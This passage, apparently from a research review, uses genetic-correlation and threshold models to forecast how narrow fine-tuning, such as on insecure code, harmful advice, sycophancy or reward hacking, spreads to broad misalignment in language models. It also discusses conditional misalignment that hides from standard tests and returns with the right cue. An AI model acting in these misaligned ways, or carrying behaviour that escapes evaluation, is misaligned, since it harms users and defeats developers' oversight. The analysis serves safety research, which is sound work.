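Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and noise in single runs lowers the correlation between mirrored effects. But noise should also lower the agreement between models, which was slightly higher for supervised fine-tuning (0.71) than for GRPO (0.63). Noise is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the two methods in the correlation between mirrored effects.

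Noise cannot explain asymmetries that recur. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, the same pair of tasks had the largest difference between directions in all three conditions tested. With Qwen3-32B, the difference was 8.16 percentage points (95 percent interval, 5.71 to 10.51).

Floor and ceiling effects can hide a link in one direction. If a model is never narcissistic, training for honesty cannot make it less narcissistic, even if training for narcissism makes it less honest. Hunter and colleagues left out pairs in which a trait near the end of the scale had barely moved. A floor or ceiling can shrink an effect but would not normally reverse it, so it doesn't explain the opposite signs under steering.

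Generic drift is a more serious rival explanation. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model care less about the user, training for cooperation will reduce care, but training for care need not change cooperation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a simple case with favorite colors as the traits. The untrained model gave blue an average probability of 88.5 percent, and training for other colors broadly lowered that probability. These shared shifts appeared early, before more specific effects, so short training runs may give especially unequal results in the two directions.

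The share of the effects that drift could explain can be estimated roughly. Drift predicted the effects of supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58, or about a third of their variance. If everything else were perfectly symmetric, mirrored effects would have a correlation of about 0.66. Noise could lower that by at most another 0.31, because the three models' results had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other. That leaves 0.35, about twice the measured 0.18. Differences in pressure between datasets could account for some of the remaining gap, so the case for the imitation explanation is weaker than the contrast between 0.56 and 0.18 suggests. Hunter and colleagues' published data could be used to subtract drift and repeat the comparison for both methods.

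Large training steps could break symmetry as many generations of selection do, by changing J differently in each run. This doesn't easily explain the steering results, because the scores changed almost linearly with steering strength. Allowing for a curve typically explained only another 6 to 7.5 percent of the variance. This explanation is harder to judge for fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues' GRPO runs could last 15 updates, about twice as many as in supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen models, but the number of updates doesn't show how far the parameters moved.

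The optimizer can make the link asymmetric even in one small step. With the sign-based steps that Adam takes early in training, rewarding warmth in the two-parameter model lowers terseness, but rewarding terseness raises warmth by 0.01. So even with GRPO, the link should not be perfectly symmetric if training uses such an optimizer.

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing the objective while keeping the training procedure almost the same. This would mean sampling answers from the original model and fine-tuning on them, with each answer weighted by how far its score for the trait is above or below average. The procedure resembles supervised fine-tuning, but its first step follows the gradient of the score, as in GRPO. If the imitation explanation is right, mirrored effects should agree about as well as they did for GRPO. If their correlation stays near 0.18, that explanation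 is probably wrong.

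## How far a forecast holds across settings, training time and models

Researchers use particular prompts to measure the links between behaviors, at one point in training and on a few models. A developer will want to use the results under other conditions.

### One trait in two environments

In *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, Falconer (1952) proposed treating performance in two environments as two genetically correlated traits, so that the two-trait formula applies. Suppose a breeder wants cows that give more milk on poor pasture but selects them on rich pasture. Progress will be r_A × h_rich / h_poor times what equally strong selection on poor pasture would achieve. If r_A is 0.8 and the heritabilities are equal, the breeder will make 80 percent as much progress. With the same r_A, selecting on rich pasture would work better only if heritability there were more than 1.56 times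 as high as on poor pasture. Falconer thought such cases would be rare.

The correlation can be low even when the environments seem similar. Nielsen and Andersen selected mice for faster or slower growth on either a normal or a low-protein diet (described in Falconer 1990, *Selection in different environments*). The low-protein diet slowed growth by only 16 percent, but the realized genetic correlation between growth on the two diets was 0.25 in the lines selected for faster growth and 0.29 in those selected for slower growth. *Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters reveals environment-responsive loci influencing reproductive performance* reports that, for one measure of heifer fertility, the correlation fell from 0.99 between similar environments to 0.18 between the most different ones.

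Pavličev and Cheverud (2015), in *Constraints Evolve*, note that pleiotropy and dependence on the environment are mathematically equivalent, so researchers can use whichever description is more convenient. For a language model, G can treat dangerous medical advice and dangerous cooking advice as two traits, or sycophancy under two different system prompts as two traits. Warmth training raised error rates by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on what the user wrote, and a matrix with a separate trait for each situation could forecast each increase. This larger matrix would be harder to estimate.

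### The threshold model

Many behaviors are yes-or-no, such as whether an answer gives dangerous advice. Geneticists handle such traits with the threshold model, which Sewall Wright introduced to explain the number of toes in guinea pigs. In this model, each animal has a hidden liability, a normally distributed total of many genetic and environmental influences, and the trait appears only if this total exceeds a threshold. Geneticists then use the breeder's equation to forecast the average liability instead of the percentage of animals with the trait.

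The probit function converts a rate into the average liability's distance from the threshold, in standard deviations. A rate of 50 percent has a probit of 0, 84 percent a probit of about 1, and 2.3 percent a probit of about −2. The same change in liability can therefore change the rate by very different amounts, depending on the starting rate. An increase of half a standard deviation raises a rate of 50 percent to 69 percent, but raises 2 percent only to 6 percent and 0.1 percent only to 0.5 percent.

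In a language model, individual answers take the place of animals. Hunter and colleagues' stretched scale has much the same purpose as the probit.

### Unsafe advice inside and outside the training subject

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful medical or sports advice, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate a millionfold, along with other settings, and measured how often each model showed the trained behavior on the training subject and on others, such as cooking and home repair.

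For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models fell close to one line:

probit(outside rate) = intercept + slope × probit(inside rate)

If the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.6, an inside rate of 50 percent (probit 0) corresponds to an outside rate of 31 percent (probit −0.5). An inside rate of 90 percent (probit 1.28) corresponds to an outside rate of 61 percent (probit 0.27).

Mukherjee and colleagues took the probit scale from research on classifiers, but the threshold model in genetics gives a reason to expect a straight line. If each training step raises liability outside the subject by 0.6 times as much as inside it, the probits will fall on a line with a slope of 0.6. In Lande's equation, this ratio is G_AB / G_AA when the data select only for the behavior inside the subject. The step size cancels out, and the line stays straight even if G grows or shrinks during training,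 provided that G_AB and G_AA change in proportion.

The line explained at least 90 percent of the variance (R² ≥ 0.9) in all 14 of the main comparisons. That figure is somewhat flattering, because the runs ranged from almost no learning to inside rates of up to 98 percent, and a wide range makes R² high even when individual predictions are poor. A better test was to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth:

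| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² for a model left out of the fit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median typical error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A negative R² means the line predicted worse than the left-out model's own average would have. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B trained on sports advice and tested on cooking, where the outside rate hardly varied and the typical error was 14 points. When OLMo learned bad sports advice, its medical advice also changed much less than other models' did, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66.

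These predictions use the inside rate after training, so a developer could not make them from the data alone. The developer would have to fine-tune the model, measure the behavior in the training subject, and already have a line from other models for the same pair of subjects. The study follows one behavior across subjects and does not test whether bad medical advice leads to power-seeking.

Changing the judge or its criteria helps test the threshold model. A stricter definition of "unsafe" raises the threshold. If the threshold rises equally in both subjects, the intercept should change but the slope should not. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers with their own criteria and with those of Betley and colleagues. The share of answers counted as unsafe fell from 25.4 to 4.3 percent. Across three combinations of judge and criteria, the slopes for medical advice and home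 repair stayed between about 0.56 and 0.70.

### Training choices and the slope

Learning rate and training time mostly moved models along the same line. Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, and the rank of a LoRA adapter also made little difference to the slope. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, slopes differed by at most 0.13 across six weight-decay settings, and by at most 0.13 between full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256.

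Training only part of the model changed the slope for unsafe advice. Training only the last three layers of the same Qwen model gave a lower slope than full fine-tuning for all ten pairs of subjects, with a median difference of 0.28. Training only the first three layers sometimes gave a steeper one. For OLMo, trained on medical advice and tested on sports, the slope was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three.

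In the training equation, freezing layers sets part of C to zero. In a made-up example, one unit of change in an early parameter raises liability by 1 inside the subject and 0.9 outside, while one unit in a late parameter raises it by 1 inside and 0.3 outside. Training both by the same amount gives a slope of 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. Training only the early parameter gives 0.9, and training only the late one gives 0.3. Halving the learning rate leaves all three slopes unchanged.

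LoRA also restricts training, but in every layer, so it probably reduces the inside and outside effects by similar proportions and leaves their ratio about the same. This fits Malladi and colleagues' proof that LoRA with a high enough rank hardly changes the tangent kernel, although the proof doesn't cover rank 1. Weight decay acts on all parameters regardless of which behavior they affect, so it mainly slows learning.

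This explains how freezing layers can change the slope, but not why later layers have more local effects, which Mukherjee and colleagues leave open. Steering was most effective in the middle layers and showed no consistent trend in slope with depth, so the layers where steering best elicits unsafe advice aren't simply those where training spreads it furthest. The pattern recurred in a question-answering task scored against reference answers, so the judge model can't fully explain it.

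Training the last layers instead of the first lowers the outside rate mainly when a model has learned the behavior well. The researchers compared pairs of runs with nearly equal inside rates, in which one run trained the first three layers and the other trained the last three. The outside rate was a median of only 2 points lower with the last three, but 28 points lower where both inside rates were at least 50 percent. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference because the behavior was about as common outside the training subject as inside it, so sycophancy in law and sycophancy in finance are close to being one trait.

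An earlier experiment with insecure code suggests that LoRA rank does matter. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) of FAR.AI trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. Models trained at higher ranks always learned the code better, but misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. Cundy argues that a small adapter has too little room to learn a new skill, so it amplifies a persona the model already has, while a large adapter can learn the skill itself.

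If this result is right, misalignment can fall while task learning improves, so a single rising line can't describe how the two are related. But the evidence is weak. Misalignment was only around 2 percent, most of it came from two questions, and a rise from 1 to 2 percent is a shift of 0.27 standard deviations on the probit scale. Cundy also had to store the model's parameters at lower precision at ranks above 192, where misalignment was falling. Models that learned the code better also answered in code more often, which made the test more likely to discard their answers as incoherent. The two studies used different data, so rank could still matter for insecure code even if it doesn't for bad advice.

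### System prompts and triggers

Changing the system prompt can switch a side effect on or off. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of four behaviors under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviors included sycophancy, reward hacking and mentioning goblins. For each fine-tuned model, they subtracted the behavior's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means the behavior stayed narrow.

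Zhao and colleagues expected a trained behavior to spread further when the training prompt brings out a persona close to the model's default, which they think influences behavior under every prompt. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those under the default prompt. Greater distance correlated with narrower learning, on average at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Similarly, the genetic correlation in the heifers fell as their environments became less alike. The researchers regard distance as a way to rank training prompts, not as a calibrated forecast of how far a behavior will spread.

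They also tested the idea by changing the distance. They trained one model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under the default prompt, then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt. Reward hacking was then equally common under the mentor prompt and elsewhere, whereas without the first step it was 18.5 points more common under the mentor prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep a behavior narrow by penalizing changes in the model's answers under the default prompt. After goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" without the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others. With the penalty, the figures were 61 and 4.5 percent. A breeder who holds one trait steady while selecting on another keeps only 1 − r_A² of the response, or 19 percent if r_A is 0.9. Goblin mentions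 under the training prompt did not fall when the penalty was added, so goblin-mentioning under the two kinds of prompt must be easier to separate than its usual spread suggests, unless longer or stronger training made up for the loss.

The trigger words mentioned earlier are the extreme case, and some remedies for emergent misalignment can accidentally create triggers. *Conditional misalignment* reports that mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterward, can remove misalignment on standard tests but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the training context. With the right cue, these models are as broadly misaligned as models trained without the harmless data.

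Nobody can list every possible cue, but activations help narrow the search. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring back a suppressed behavior produced activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicted the behavior's return better than the prompts' wording did. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on particular test questions to predict how well a fine-tuned model would do on them. Similarity of activations between two settings may therefore be a rough substitute for their genetic correlation, and it can be measured before training.

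### Why G changes

Selection changes G by changing gene frequencies, and a gene that has lost one of its two variants no longer contributes to G. Selection also creates linkage disequilibrium, because an animal with a poor variant of one gene becomes a parent only if its other genes make up for it. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, mutation and drift will alter G within tens to hundreds of generations even without selection.

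Selection for particular combinations of traits can change their correlation directly, as *How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?* notes. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* describes four generations of selection on white campion to weaken the genetic correlation between flower number and leaf area per gram. The correlation went from 0.64 to −0.96 in one line but was still 0.47 in the other, so the same selection does not always have the same effect on G.

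G can also be quite stable. *Predicting the future* describes an experiment by Mallard and colleagues, who revived frozen ancestors of worms that had adapted to high salt for 50 generations. Adaptation had reduced the genetic variance along G's main axis without changing the axis's direction. Zu and colleagues likewise found that selection for tall plants changed G, but G from the control plants still predicted the direction of most responses. Predictions based on G from the tall line would have badly underestimated those responses. A forecaster should therefore measure G in the starting population, and trust the directions it predicts for longer than the sizes.

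The closest parallel to fine-tuning is a change in the genes' effects on traits. Pavličev and Cheverud describe a maize mutation that doubled the lysine, a nutrient, in the kernels but made them soft and vulnerable to insects. Breeders then removed this side effect by finding variants of other genes that kept the kernels hard. Each fine-tuning update can likewise change J, the effects of the parameters on behavior, although fine-tuning has no gene variants to use up.

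Zhao and colleagues found that earlier fine-tuning can change how far a newly trained behavior spreads across system prompts. When they taught a model sycophancy under various system prompts, it was 20.7 points more common under the training prompt than under others. The gap was only 7.4 points when the model had first undergone goblin training under the default prompt. That training was unrelated to sycophancy, but it moved the other prompts' activations closer to the default prompt's. A response matrix measured before one round of fine-tuning may therefore be out of date for the next.

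### Late onset in 12 open models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, instead of using a few striking questions. One of the sentences was about what the model would do if someone betrayed it. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code and ran most comparisons with two random seeds.

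GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, did so with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. In the seven open-model runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint at which the model did not differ significantly from its control came after 8 to 36 of the 40 training steps. The average of 93 percent of task performance mentioned earlier includes two runs that had reached only 75 and 87 percent by that checkpoint.

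A side effect that appears only after a model has nearly mastered its task doesn't look linear. But the threshold model produces the same pattern from a straight line. With an invented intercept of −2.5 and a slope of 0.6, the rates are:

| Insecure code on the training task | Misaligned answers elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 93% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 13.5% |
| 99.9% | 26% |

Liability rises steadily outside the task, but most of the visible misalignment appears after the task seems almost fully learned. Detection adds to the delay, because a rate of 0.6 percent in 720 answers is about four bad answers, which a significance test can't distinguish from none. A "safe" checkpoint therefore means that the test found no difference, and a test with more answers might have put the onset earlier.

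The table also reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that ordinary training settings can't reduce the spread of a behavior without weakening the behavior itself. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default, which eliminated 76.5 percent of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of its task performance. Both findings can hold because, near the ceiling, a large step back along the line may weaken the trained behavior only a little. In the table, moving back from 99.9 to 93 percent on the task cuts misaligned answers by four-fifths.

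Prompts that encourage bad behavior can reveal liability that normally stays below the threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models system prompts that told them, for example, to be evil or to write insecure code. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 27 percent for the secure-code control and 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model. On the probit scale, it had moved about three-quarters of the way from the control to the fully trained model. DeepSeek-V3.1 had moved only about a quarter of the way under the "evil" prompt, so the late onset of its misalignment looks more genuine.

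*An Emergent Mirage* reports no repeatable internal shift that signaled the onset of misalignment. The models' activations drifted back and forth whether alignment was improving or getting worse. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but irregular drift also fits poorly with the assumptions of a linear forecast.

With bad medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned, and on average the misalignment was detectable once training error had fallen by 39 percent of its eventual drop. Stopping training early could not produce a model that had learned the task without becoming misaligned. The threshold model did not predict this, but it can account for it with a higher line, because medical advice is closer to the test sentences than code is.

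Schreiber and Goldstein's saved checkpoints could be used to test directly whether a threshold explains the late onset of misaligned answers. If it does, the rate of misaligned answers plotted against the rate of insecure code, both on the probit scale, should form a straight line. If the line clearly bends upward, the link between the two grew stronger during training, and a forecast from the original model would be too low.

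### Large and small models

The effect of insecure code increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, and for medical advice the correlation was 0.90. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that a few very large models may account for the insecure-code result, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Still, a developer who measured the side effects of insecure code on an 8-billion-parameter model would have concluded there were none.

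The narrow range of model sizes limits what we can conclude from the shared lines. Mukherjee and colleagues' largest model has only twice as many parameters as their smallest. Liu and colleagues' trait matrices, which agreed closely between models, came from models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. There is some evidence for using one model's forecast for another of similar size, but nobody has shown that this works for a model 50 times larger.

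Variation between random seeds also limits forecast accuracy, even within one model. On a ten-point scale, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered Llama-3.1-70B's alignment by 0.99 points relative to its control with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant, so the model counts as misaligned in only one of the two runs. A forecast of a 1.5-point drop would have missed each result by about half a point.
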